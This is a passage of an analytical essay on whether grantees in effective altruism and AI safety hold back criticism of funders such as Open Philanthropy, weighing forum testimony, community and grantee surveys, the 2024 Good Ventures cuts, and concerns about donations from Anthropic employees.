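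John Halstead, who also wrote the detailed reply to "Doing EA Better", thought most of these opinions were not taboo, since EAs already debated many of them in public. He had publicly criticized a charity evaluator himself and, as far as he knew, had not suffered for it. In his experience, people lost standing "for bad arguments, not for weird conclusions", although his own fear of criticizing diversity does not fit this.

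One commenter replied that public debate about an opinion doesn't show that people feel free to express it. The commenter suggested comparing how many people say something publicly with how many believe it, an idea borrowed from the blogger Scott Alexander. If 20 people argue publicly for a view that 25 hold, few are keeping quiet. If 400 hold it, most may be afraid to speak, although many may just have nothing to add. The form can't provide this ratio because its answers came only from people who felt reluctant and chose to say so.

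Another commenter, who had never studied philosophy, was afraid of losing arguments. They said they could call themselves a utilitarian without explanation, but would have to defend not being one to a room full of people with philosophy degrees. This is first-hand testimony about discomfort unrelated to money.

The form was also easy to manipulate. Anyone could fill it in as many times as they liked, and people had shared it on parts of Reddit that were hostile to EA. One answer called the movement "a waste of money and time". A commenter pointed out that one person could invent several frightened victims of the same colleague. Another commenter read every answer and saw no sign of this, but hadn't looked in depth. Someone suggested accepting answers only from forum users with more than 100 points. That would keep out most trolls, but also the junior staff who never post, who may have the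 most reason to be afraid.

### Pressure from an employer

A third forum user asked about pressure from employers after reading a comment by Saulius, a former researcher at Rethink Priorities. Saulius had told Open Philanthropy in an email that he didn't think EAs should fund many researchers on wild animal welfare, because he didn't consider it a very promising cause. He said Rethink's management had told him off for it. Marcus Davis, Rethink's co-chief executive, publicly explained the organization's policy on sharing controversial information.

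The researcher was willing to be candid with a funder, but by his account his employer objected. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager in the discussion, thought funders could tell one researcher's opinion from an organization's position. If he is right, employers may sometimes suppress views that the funder would have been happy to hear.

The forum user's form asked "how much pressure" people felt against publicly expressing views that differed from those of their manager or organization, with five possible answers from no pressure to extreme pressure. Respondents could also give their name, job, manager and employer, and anyone could read the submissions. The user warned that the more people shared, the easier they would be to identify. Those with the most to fear therefore had good reason not to answer, or to leave out details that would have let others check their answers.

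The form had no question about funders, so someone who reported extreme pressure could have a manager who dislikes disagreement or one who is afraid of Open Philanthropy. Some pressure is also normal. For example, a government employee commented that they had a duty to speak candidly inside their organization but not to share restricted information outside it.

The user who made the form had publicly disagreed with the organization they worked for as a contractor. They reported feeling mild pressure, which they attributed to such disagreement being unusual, and had no trouble renewing their contract.

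In *Poll*, a forum user asked others to vote on whether, and how far in advance, critics should notify an organization before publishing something that could seriously damage its reputation. One commenter suggested three weeks and another suggested two, while a third opposed anything that would make criticism harder. The poll did not ask whether anyone was afraid, but a rule requiring notice would matter to frightened critics because contacting an organization gives it a chance to work out who they are. One voter made an exception for cases in which notice might compromise a source.

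### Thirteen conversations at a conference

The forum user who collected criticisms at an EA conference in San Francisco spoke to 13 people during its last eight hours. The user had suspected that EA encouraged people to abandon conventional careers and then let them fail, and asked the first four people whether EA had helped or failed them. Most said EA had made their lives much better, so the user dropped the theory and asked the other nine whether they had any criticisms, or whether EA could have served them better.

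A few attendees had nothing bad to say. Most of the 28 complaints listed came from the others, and they included too much emphasis on AI and a quiet room that was too small. One attendee doubted that it was wise to give lots of money to young, inexperienced people who wanted to work on AI safety. Another had felt judged for still caring about climate change. None of the entries describes a fear of losing a grant.

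This is weak evidence that such fears were not the first thing on attendees' minds. But the collector asked for criticisms, not for reasons to keep quiet about them, and a grantee might not admit to a stranger at an event that they are afraid of a funder. The collector also looked for unhappy people and found hardly any, but people who had left the movement, or whom organizers had turned away, would not have been at the conference.

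### How non-response can hide the answer

A larger sample doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose someone surveys all 1,000 members of a movement about whether they hold back criticism. Of the 150 who answer, 60 say yes, or 40%.

The other 850 members might all speak freely, in which case only the 60 hold back, or 6% of the membership. Or all 850 might be too frightened even to answer. Then 910 people hold back, or 91%. The survey is consistent with anything in between:

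| Share of the 850 non-respondents who hold back | Share of all 1,000 members who hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 14.5% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 91% |

If *r* is the share of people who respond, *a* is the share of respondents who hold back and *b* is the share of non-respondents who do, then the share of all members who hold back is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. The survey measures *r* and *a* but not *b*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The gap between the lowest and highest possible results is therefore 1 − *r*, or 85 percentage points here. To reduce it to 20 points, the organizers would need answers from 800 people.

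The usual margin of error understates the uncertainty. For 150 answers, it is about 8 points either way, which suggests that between 32% and 48% of members hold back. That range is valid only if the people who answered are a random sample of the membership. With this subject they probably aren't, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Frightened people may not trust the survey, which would make 40% too low. People with a grievance may be especially keen to answer, which would make it too high.

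Even the range from 6% to 91% assumes that everyone who answered told the truth. Nobody can calculate such a range for an open form on a forum, because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

### Rethink Priorities' surveys

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports the largest survey here that asked about a funder by name. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the effective altruism community about the collapse of FTX, and 1,312 people answered. Of these, 1,012 answered as part of the regular EA Survey, and 300 used a separate link for people who had already completed it.

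A year later, between December 11, 2023 and January 3, 2024, Rethink ran a smaller follow-up with 398 respondents. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024) reported the results in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*. Rethink also included two questions about sharing EA with others in the regular survey for 2024, which had 2,078 respondents in total. These are the results from the three surveys that come closest to the subject of holding back:

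| What people said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FTX gave them concerns about EA "meta" organizations, such as Open Philanthropy | Dec 2022 | 58% |
| FTX gave them concerns about the leaders of those organizations | Dec 2022 | 48% |
| They had lost substantial trust in EA public figures or leaders | Dec 2022 | 31% |
| They were less likely to associate with EA publicly | Dec 2022 | 38% |
| EA had a vacuum of leadership | Dec 2023 – Jan 2024 | 41% |
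| They had stopped saying "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | Dec 2023 – Jan 2024 | 31% |
| They had stopped engaging with online EA spaces | Dec 2023 – Jan 2024 | 7% |
| They were comfortable telling others about their involvement (above the midpoint) | 2024 | 53% |
| They were comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces (above the midpoint) | 2024 | 70% |

Several of these answers describe people holding something back from the outside world. Someone who stops using the name "EA" after a fraud scandal is protecting their own or their project's reputation. They may still be happy to tell a program officer that a grant was a mistake.

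In 2022, large majorities told Rethink that they tended to trust each of the three organizations it asked about: Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Average trust was highest in Open Philanthropy. The most engaged respondents trusted it more than other respondents did, although they were also more worried about the movement's organizations and leaders in general. By the follow-up, trust in Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly, but most respondents still trusted it.

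These results are evidence that the community did not widely regard Open Philanthropy as malicious. They are much weaker evidence about whether people feared criticizing it, because someone can trust a funder to spend its money well and still doubt that it takes criticism well. Gooen, for example, respected most of the funders who made him nervous. Respondents who prioritized longtermist causes trusted Open Philanthropy more, so people who disagreed with its strategy may have trusted it less than the average respondent did.

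In the follow-up, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers invited respondents to write down why they were dissatisfied with the community, so people could mention fear without being prompted. The researchers sorted the 304 responses into categories based on what people had written, and none of the categories was for being afraid to speak. Among those who gave a reason, 22% cited the choice of causes as a very important one, 20% cited leadership and 18% cited scandals. Other categories were funding, which included complaints about centralization, and poor reasoning, which included groupthink and excessive deference.

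If half the community had been furious about the danger of criticizing funders, the survey responses would probably have shown it. But some responses that mentioned it could have been categorized under leadership, funding or poor reasoning. A smaller group might also be afraid to criticize funders without this being their main complaint about EA.

The follow-up's results also varied with how respondents reached the survey. Some came through an email to people who had taken the previous EA Survey, and most of the others came from the EA Forum. Those from the Forum were less satisfied on average and more likely to mention most of the reasons for dissatisfaction. The researchers also expected people who had drastically reduced their involvement to be much less likely to answer.

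All three surveys covered donors, students and others in the movement as well as people living on grants. The published results do not report separately on AI safety researchers or on people whose income depended on Open Philanthropy. In a future survey, Rethink could ask whether respondents' salaries depend on a particular funder and whether they have kept quiet about a criticism of it. It could then compare grantees with respondents who do not depend on the funder.

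### Funders' surveys of their own grantees

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Managing Funder Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* that potential grantees "often fear that giving critical feedback could jeopardize their funding". Its staff got little pushback by default and worried that they were making mistakes nobody wanted to tell them about.

A funder has little reason to exaggerate how much people fear it, so this remark is better evidence than a similar one from a critic. It supports the claim that some people hold back because of funders. But "often" is too vague to show how common this is, and the remark may partly reflect what philanthropists in general believe about grantees. It also isn't evidence that the fear is justified.

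Open Philanthropy encouraged its program officers to draw out criticism in several ways. They could ask what *other* people might dislike about its work, so that a grantee could raise a complaint without presenting it as their own. They could volunteer criticisms of themselves, or seek out people too powerful to care what a funder thought. When possible, they were supposed to change something in response, so that critics felt rewarded. A commenter suggested also paying a prize to the grantees who most changed the funder's mind. Open Philanthropy replied that such prizes could take a lot of work to get right, and that it was often looking for smaller comments on how its processes affected grantees.

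Open Philanthropy also surveyed its grantees periodically, and allowed or required them to answer anonymously. Grantees are the right people to ask, but when a funder runs the survey itself, they have to trust the organization they may be afraid of to protect their anonymity. A small grantee with an unusual project could easily reveal its identity in a written answer.

GiveWell, which funds global health programs and not AI safety, has published results from surveys of this kind. *Results from GiveWell's First Grantee Survey* (GiveWell, 2025) covers the first, from July 2024. GiveWell wrote to 55 people at 40 organizations it had investigated for grants, and 32 people answered anonymously. They rated its investigation process 4.2 out of 5 on average. Thirteen commented on how GiveWell managed expectations about timing, and most of them thought it could do better.

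In 2025, GiveWell invited 122 people to take its survey and received 80 responses. The average rating rose to 4.6, with particularly high scores for honest and transparent communication. Grantees will evidently complain about delays when a funder surveys them anonymously. GiveWell's summaries don't report whether anyone had previously been afraid to complain or had withheld a more serious criticism.

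The overall response rate of 66% is good, but it differed greatly between groups. Only 5 of the 22 people whose investigations had not led to a grant replied, compared with 75 of the other 100. The ratings come almost entirely from people whom GiveWell had decided to fund. Rejected applicants may have been less satisfied, or may have had no reason to spend time on the survey. Even if GiveWell had asked about withheld criticism, the 42 missing answers would have left a range of 34 percentage points for the share of all 122 people who had withheld it.

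A funder could use randomized response to make it safer for grantees to say whether they have withheld criticism of the funder. Each grantee privately flips a coin before answering, then says "yes" regardless of the truth if it comes up heads and answers honestly if it comes up tails. A "yes" then doesn't prove that a grantee withheld criticism, because the coin may have come up heads.

The funder can still estimate how many grantees have held back. Suppose 300 grantees take part and 186 say yes. About 150 of the 300 will have flipped heads and said yes automatically. The other 36 yeses come from the roughly 150 who answered honestly, which suggests that about 24% of grantees had held back. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way instead of 5. The technique does not help with people who never respond, and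 a grantee who distrusts the funder enough can still say "no" when the coin comes up heads.

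## Reports from AI safety organizations, 2024 to 2026

The surveys did not report separately on AI safety, but people in the field have made their own complaints about Open Philanthropy. The most detailed ones followed a 2024 change in what its main donor would fund. A forum user had tried to collect such complaints in early 2023, with little success.

### An invitation to criticize Open Philanthropy

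The user had read the argument that EAs resist deep critiques, and a remark by Moskovitz that the EA Forum served as an appeals board for Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest. But the forum seemed to contain few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy, so the user invited people to post some, beginning with its funding of technical alignment, research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

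The post listed organizations that had recently received substantial funding, all of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. The user concluded that living there was essential and that strong or intimate connections with Open Philanthropy's staff seemed "almost necessary". The user blamed the structure, not any individual, and proposed letting a larger pool of people make grants and publishing how much money in each field went to organizations whose leaders had been in intimate relationships with grantmakers.

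A commenter replied that the list was only a subset and posted Open Philanthropy's public alignment grants of $1 million or more from 2021 and 2022. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley nonprofit, had received $265,000. Open Philanthropy had made no public grant to the AI company Anthropic, although FTX had funded it.

Another commenter, who had spent time in Berkeley, offered an innocent explanation for the pattern. The commenter said that people who care about AI safety move there because everyone else in the field is there. Those who have been around longest end up running organizations or making grants, and they share offices, parties and friends. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would leave many grantmakers unable to date anyone they knew. The commenter also suspected that a larger pool of grantmakers would mostly be people who already received grants.

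A list of successful grantees can't show whether connections win grants or good researchers simply gather in one place, because it omits applicants from elsewhere who were turned down. None of the replies to the public request for complaints about the funder described such a rejection, or a criticism that someone had withheld. But the people with the most to lose had little reason to reply.

### Good Ventures narrows its giving

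Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, wrote on the EA Forum in June that Good Ventures would leave a handful of areas and had no plans to enter new ones in the near term. Good Ventures said the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Berger apologized to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it. He warned that depending so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes.

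The 5% is a share of Good Ventures' giving, so it is a poor measure of how much the affected groups lost. A grant that is a tiny fraction of a foundation's giving can be most of an organization's budget. One commenter argued that such a dominant funder had a duty to phase out its support gradually, since many people in a small field would be looking for new money at once.

Berger named only one affected area, research into whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Commenters worked out others, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates. They asked for a full list but did not get one.

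Moskovitz joined the discussion in comments that the forum now labels as anonymous because he deleted his account, though the replies often address him by name. He explained that funding an area used up his energy, attention and political influence as well as money, and caused him stress. For example, people in San Francisco associated him with the controversial district attorney Chesa Boudin because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Boudin, although Moskovitz had not voted for him. He had once proposed endowing independent grantmakers, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for what those grantmakers funded.

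He declined to explain specific decisions because he thought each explanation would give people something new to attack. This is understandable, but it probably makes grantees more cautious, because a grantee who has to guess which subjects are off limits will avoid more of them than one who knows. Another commenter regretted that Open Philanthropy's public statements, which had once seemed very frank, now seemed carefully crafted to be defensible.

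Good Ventures later reversed part of the change. Berger reported on October 1, 2025 that it was again open to research on the moral status of AI and would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case.

### Did groups lose money for their associations?

Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, argued on LessWrong that the announcement misdescribed what had happened. He wrote that if a funder withdraws from a subject, an organization that works on several subjects should still be able to get money for the others. He said Open Philanthropy had instead blacklisted whole groups because of ideas, identities or causes associated with them, "no matter how cost-effective your other work is".

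When someone asked for examples, he named Lightcone, the educational programs SPARC and ESPR, and community building around AI safety and rationality in the Czech Republic. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy to him, with possible exceptions for groups that did only a little of the excluded work.

Moskovitz's own comments support much of this. He wrote that he had first tried to take "a scalpel" to the problem, but his impressions when approving grants hadn't predicted the outcomes well enough, so he needed to make broader cuts. He said he also didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough to leave the decisions to its staff, and no longer wanted to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

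The donor and his critic agree that some groups lost funding for reasons other than the quality of their projects, but disagree about whether that was reasonable. Neither describes the cuts as a penalty for criticizing a funder, so the dispute is not evidence of retaliation in the sense used here. But a grantee could learn from it that they might lose funding for inviting the wrong speaker or publishing a strange idea.

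Habryka has made many other claims about Open Philanthropy, and some of them rest on much better evidence than others:

| What Habryka said | His basis | Response or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong | His own organization | Nobody in the discussion disputed it |
| It discouraged him from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, another funding program | His own dealings | Much of this came up in casual conversations, and he said declining to fund the work was "not a crazy decision" |
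| Other groups got strong hints that entering an excluded area could cost them all their funding | What he had heard from or about them | He did not name the groups |
| Almost none of the people who shaped AI safety could still get money for the work they thought most important | Prediction | He added exceptions, and a researcher at an AI company called an earlier wording "obviously false" |
| Publicly criticizing Moskovitz could make a grant much less likely | His "honest best guess" | He gave no example |

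The first two claims are first-hand, but they are about money and discouragement, not about Habryka hiding his views. He told Moskovitz in the same discussion that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world". He had already lost most of what Open Philanthropy could take away, so his frankness is weak evidence of what a current grantee would dare to say. He also has a stake because he builds alternatives to the funder he criticizes. In a later conversation with Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects, he called philanthropy "one of the most cursed games" and discussed his plans for a better grantmaking platform.

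The third claim would be the most important if someone could confirm it. An organization that received such a hint and dropped a project would have changed its work out of fear, and the public would see neither the hint nor the project. One of these organizations could confirm the claim by publishing an email or describing a meeting. But Habryka thought Open Philanthropy would never state the constraints directly, and that groups that missed the signals would get less money. If he is right, there may be no email to publish. Reduced funding wouldn't confirm the claim either, because a funder might also give a group less after becoming less impressed with its work.

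### A chilling effect inside the funder

In one exchange with Habryka, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused a chilling effect on people who worked at Open Philanthropy, many of whom, he said, agreed with Habryka rather than with him. He wrote that he had not been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it. Habryka offered to send him examples as he noticed them.

Moskovitz conceded this in public, which is unusual for a donor. He said he was relying on Habryka's reading of the staff, which he trusted more than his own because he did not work in their office. His concession therefore shows that he found the report believable, but it adds little independent evidence that the effect existed.

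One remedy Open Philanthropy had recommended was for its program officers to draw criticism out of grantees. Silence among a funder's staff would weaken that remedy. A program officer who is reluctant to disagree with the donor may not pass on a grantee's criticism or recommend the grantee's unusual project, so even a candid grantee could have no effect.

An anonymous commenter, who wanted to protect their sources and their own identity, claimed to know that Open Philanthropy had told its staff it was dropping certain areas, not that they should look for other donors to support those areas. Berger replied that his post had twice invited other funders to get in touch. The public exchange partly corrected the rumor, as the commenter ended up believing that Open Philanthropy was more open to outside money than they had thought.

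Two users in the discussion also had very different impressions of how much grantees complain. One had never seen anyone except Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. The other had heard "so much frustration & disappointment" about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with plenty of praise. Both may be right if people complain about the organization and not the donor, or mostly complain in private.

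### Reputation or responsibility

In April 2025, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton published *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview with Habryka. His main claim was that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to pose an *obviously* low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

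The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided and said Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. They also invited anyone else who wanted to argue with Habryka to record a separate episode.

A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected this account of his motives as too narrow. In the 2024 discussion, Moskovitz had said that thinking in terms of "PR risk" left out the other burdens. Habryka thought Moskovitz had confirmed the account in outline and was merely uncomfortable with its implications. The commenter agreed that reputation had played a part, but thought that reducing Moskovitz's motives to it made him look worse than he deserved. Another copy of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* includes a longer version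 of the exchange, in which the commenter suggested that Moskovitz felt morally responsible for grants he had no time to examine and hoped other donors would share the strain.

A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the EA Forum version of the interview, thought Moskovitz had cut ties mainly because he found some of the views in Habryka's community morally objectionable, but admitted to knowing little about the dispute. Moskovitz's remark about loathing a speaker he had paid to platform is consistent with this explanation, although he never ranked his reasons.

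The difference matters to a grantee deciding what to say. A donor worried about his reputation might object to anything embarrassing, including a well-argued public criticism of his own grants, but one who objects to particular views on moral grounds might not mind that criticism. If the main problem is exhaustion, the safest grantee is one who never needs defending, whatever their opinions. Moskovitz's comments give some support to each explanation, so a cautious grantee might try to guard against all three.

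One commenter, who had read only the transcript, called the interview "a self-indulgent whinge" and thought it could explain why Open Philanthropy did not want to fund Lightcone. The comment does not show what Open Philanthropy's grantmakers thought, but it illustrates that someone might air a grievance in private because others may take the complaint itself as a sign of bad judgment.

### What a refusal tells a grantee

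Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, responded to rumors of this kind on the EA Forum after the US elections of November 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's decision not to fund someone "says nothing about why", and that in his experience most guesses were wrong. He said Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of opportunities it saw, often because another funder would be a better fit or his team had other priorities that quarter.

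For a new applicant this is nearly right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a researcher has just criticized a funder, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it punishes critics by always refusing them. A fair funder would turn down 90% of new proposals anyway. If the researcher's proposal fails, the chance that the funder punishes critics rises only from 10% to about 11%:

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11

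For an existing grantee, if a fair funder refuses only 20% of renewals, the same calculation, with 0.2 in place of the last 0.9, gives about a 36% chance that a funder who refuses is unfair. The funder would still probably be fair, but the grantee would have a real reason to wonder. Muehlhauser's statement would not help much, because it does not give the reason for the refusal.

A nervous grantee could also read the statement as a warning that they will never find out why a funder made its decision. Funders have decent reasons not to explain every decision, since explanations take time and often start arguments. But telling people their guesses are wrong doesn't give them a better explanation. Even a short list of common reasons, with rough frequencies, would let them judge how likely each one was.

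Muehlhauser also said it was "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded its critics, but thought this was much less true of Good Ventures. Both could be correct, because disagreeing with a program officer about AI is different from publicly criticizing the donor.

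Muehlhauser's post also shows why grantees might look for what a funder has left out. He wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center AI policy work "to several funders". When a reader asked whether he had omitted Good Ventures on purpose, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, but that Habryka's earlier claim that Good Ventures avoided anything even slightly right of center was far from accurate.

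Habryka was therefore right that there was a political restriction, but he probably exaggerated it. He also predicted that policy groups would avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing their funding. Muehlhauser answered that many of Good Ventures' grantees dealt with Republicans, and that his team had millions of dollars available for right-of-center work but had found few good proposals. There may have been few because not many conservatives were interested in AI risk, as Muehlhauser believed at the time, or because some people had heard about the restriction and never applied.

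### Public advocacy and Anthropic

A LessWrong user wrote that they had heard "a few people in the community" say that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. Another user asked for specific experiences or cases, but no one replied with any.

The complaint is second-hand and doesn't specify who these people were, which policies they wanted or what Open Philanthropy did. It is also unclear whether anyone asked them to be quiet or they only sensed that advocacy would be unwelcome.

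Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies give people a reason to suspect a conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that anyone suppressed advocacy. In a 2023 thread about alignment funding, one commenter cited a business database that listed Moskovitz among Anthropic's funders, and noted that Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. The commenter guessed that Moskovitz had acted on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, not out of friendship. Muehlhauser later wrote that some organizations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

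Habryka, one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics, mostly disagreed with the complaint. He thought it was "slightly risky" for an Open Philanthropy grantee to criticize Anthropic, especially by telling the company to stop, but that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about this. He considered criticism of OpenAI safe because Open Philanthropy's relations with that company had already broken down. This was only his impression, but his view that the problem was small carries more weight because he had good reason to agree with the complaint.

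Another commenter was less bothered than Habryka by Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund rationalist projects, but said they had seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. They described pressure in policy work to "stay in line" and to check with others before saying or doing anything. They also thought people were much more willing to criticize action than inaction.

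The commenter's account is partly first-hand but gives no names or dates. The commenter said Open Philanthropy would probably argue that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. They acknowledged that its gatekeeping could have been useful in some cases, and thought the blocking had become less severe. The blocking may therefore have reflected a real disagreement about strategy. But advocates who expect a funder to intervene could still decide not to seek meetings with policymakers, and nobody would count the meetings that didn't happen.

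Muehlhauser denied that his team wanted grantees to go easy on AI companies. He called the companies' safety precautions inadequate and thought that grantees and their staff criticized the companies too rarely. He later posted a colleague's list of examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees making such criticisms. Habryka noticed that the list included a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded that publication. He withdrew its two writers from the list.

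The remaining examples are good evidence that some grantees criticize AI companies openly. They do not show how many others hold back, because the list, which Muehlhauser described as a convenience sample, could only include people who had spoken. It would be more useful to test whether grantees criticize Anthropic less than they criticize OpenAI for similar conduct, and whether people without Open Philanthropy funding do the same.

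### When the donors work at the company

By 2026, people were worrying less about a funder with ties to Anthropic and more about funding from Anthropic's own staff. A post on the EA Forum that year noted that the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees would soon be able to sell shares worth billions of dollars. The post predicted that much of this money would go to AI safety organizations, including some that evaluate Anthropic or propose rules for it. The OpenAI Foundation, which planned to begin large-scale AI grants in 2026, raises a similar concern.

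The author worried that organizations might lose the capacity to say that Anthropic should be constrained, even if the company was behaving well and everyone involved was sincere. The author compared this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. The author did not claim that anyone was already keeping quiet.

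The author also made predictions for the following five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Organizations that recommended binding limits on AI development would grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

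The author would count themselves wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and safety organizations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

Unlike most claims about a chilling effect, these predictions can be proven wrong, but they are about which groups get money rather than whether grantees censor themselves. If Anthropic's employees dislike proposals to pause AI development, groups that support a pause will grow slowly even if every grantee speaks freely. To detect self-censorship, someone would have to compare what researchers write about Anthropic before and after their organization starts taking its employees' money, or compare their published conclusions with earlier drafts.

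First-hand testimony about this newer kind of dependence is hard to find. Two of the more personal replies to the post came from a reader who said they had basically given up on effective altruism. The reader thought that posts like this one appeared about once a month and usually got 20 to 50 upvotes, but that people with power in the movement almost never answered them. They planned to leave once they found another community with similar intellectual standards. The reader expressed a sense of futility, as Cremer later did, and did not mention fear of losing a grant.

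The lack of testimony so far may mean little, because much of the money had not yet arrived when the post appeared, and few people could have depended on it for years. The essay also acknowledges that Anthropic's employees disagree with each other and that some might fund groups that oppose the company. A grantee with hundreds of small donors would have less to fear from offending any one of them than a grantee with a single program officer.

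But that protection is limited. Hundreds of employees can disagree about animal welfare or a conference speaker, but they all own shares in Anthropic. A report recommending that the company stop training its next model would threaten the wealth of every one of these donors.

An organization can avoid the problem by refusing Open Philanthropy's money. Habryka said ARC had mostly tried to avoid its funding because of a conflict of interest, although Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would consider doing so again. Habryka said ARC and METR then used up a large share of the money available from other funders. That left less for other groups that wanted to avoid depending on Open Philanthropy.

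## How representative and credible the reports are

The people behind these reports were in very different positions, and few of them described the same thing. These are the main reports, with Thorstad included as a counterexample:

| Source | Named? | First- or second-hand | Depended on the funder? | What someone withheld | What readers could check, and what they found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
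| Cremer and Kemp, 2021 | Yes | Second-hand about fear of funders | Her institute did, his did not | Colleagues' agreement with the paper | Grants: over $14 million to FHI, none to CSER |
| *Doing EA Better*, 2023 | No | First-hand | Most authors, by their own account | Their names and a few criticisms | Funders' ties to grantees: some on public record. Authors' jobs: no public evidence |
| *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, 2023 | No | First-hand | Yes, by the author's own account | Concerns about funding and relationships, for two years | Bailout of a conference: false, and retracted |
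| Gooen, 2023 | Yes | First-hand about nervousness, second-hand about silence | Probably | No criticism of a funder | His job: public. His conversations: no record |
| Plant, 2023 | Apparently | Second-hand | Unclear, but his institute needed donors | Other people's doubts about longtermism | Nothing about the doubters |
| RobertM, 2023 | Known employer | Second-hand | His employer took its money | Other people's disagreements | Nothing about those people |
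| Habryka, 2024–25 | Yes | First-hand about his grants, second-hand about other groups | Had already lost much of its support | Other groups' projects | Broad cuts: Moskovitz largely confirmed them. Hints to other groups: unconfirmed |
| Rowe, 2025 | Yes | Mixed | Unclear | Bad news about projects and people | One grantmaker agreed that such candor was rare |
| Open Philanthropy | As an organization | Second-hand | It was the funder | Grantees' critical feedback | No figures |
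| Thorstad, 2023 | Yes | First-hand | Until that fall | Nothing he mentioned | His blog and career: public |

Nobody in the table says under their own name that they withheld a particular criticism of their current funder. The people who describe their own silence are anonymous, and those who give their names mostly describe other people's silence. One would expect this if grantees were afraid, because a grantee who signs such an account has already overcome much of the fear, but also if some of the anonymous stories were exaggerated, because nobody can hold the people who told them to account.

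Most of the critics agree that a small number of funders have too much influence, but they disagree about who causes the silence. Cremer blamed senior colleagues who acted on their own beliefs about funders, Habryka blamed a donor's decisions, and the grantee with the burner account was afraid of the funder itself. None of them documents a case in which a funder refused a grant because the applicant had criticized it.

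### Who posts and who stays quiet

The most frightened people are the least likely to post. Gooen described a similar problem in several group houses that officially encouraged victims of sexual abuse to speak up. Few did, so many of the houses assumed that everything was fine, but he later learned of serious incidents. The victims hadn't trusted the people running the houses, despite the official policy. A funder that invites criticism and receives little could make the same mistake.

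Gooen also knew several people who had made interesting arguments against EA ideas to him in person but seemed reluctant to post them online. Even published testimony is sometimes removed later. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* originally included an anecdote about a possible blacklist, which was removed at someone's request. Readers aren't told who asked or why, so they can't tell whether the anecdote was wrong or exposed someone who wanted to stay hidden.

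Selection can also bias the reports against funders, because a rejected applicant with a grievance has more reason to write about them than a satisfied grantee does. Gooen estimated he had spent 30 hours explaining senior EA leaders' position to people, often in heated conversations. He thought many EAs felt very strongly about their leaders but understood them poorly. Such people may be sincere, but if they post more than others, forum posts will make funders look worse than they are.

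People with good experiences rarely write posts about them. Thorstad did, but only in response to an essay about discomfort. Accounts are even rarer from people who criticized a funder by email, got a polite answer and forgot about it.

Most of the reports concern Open Philanthropy, but this is not evidence that it treated critics worse than smaller funders did. As the largest funder, it will attract the most complaints just because it has the most grantees. If 5% of grantees complain about their funder, a funder with 400 grantees will receive 20 complaints and one with 40 will receive two.

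Some people also use burner accounts for convenience. Another burner account user commented on the grantee's post that they mostly used theirs when an argument "could get a bit annoying", not because they feared retribution, and asked the grantee not to speak for everyone.

An open invitation doesn't remove these biases. In *Criticism Thread*, the 2023 post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, one commenter thought it gave too much to global health charities without knowing enough about their effects on animals. Another complained that ideas were common knowledge inside the organization long before it published them. Some people evidently felt able to make these reasonable criticisms of a funder's strategy, but we can't tell from the thread what others decided to leave out.

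### Why counting posts cannot show how common the problem is

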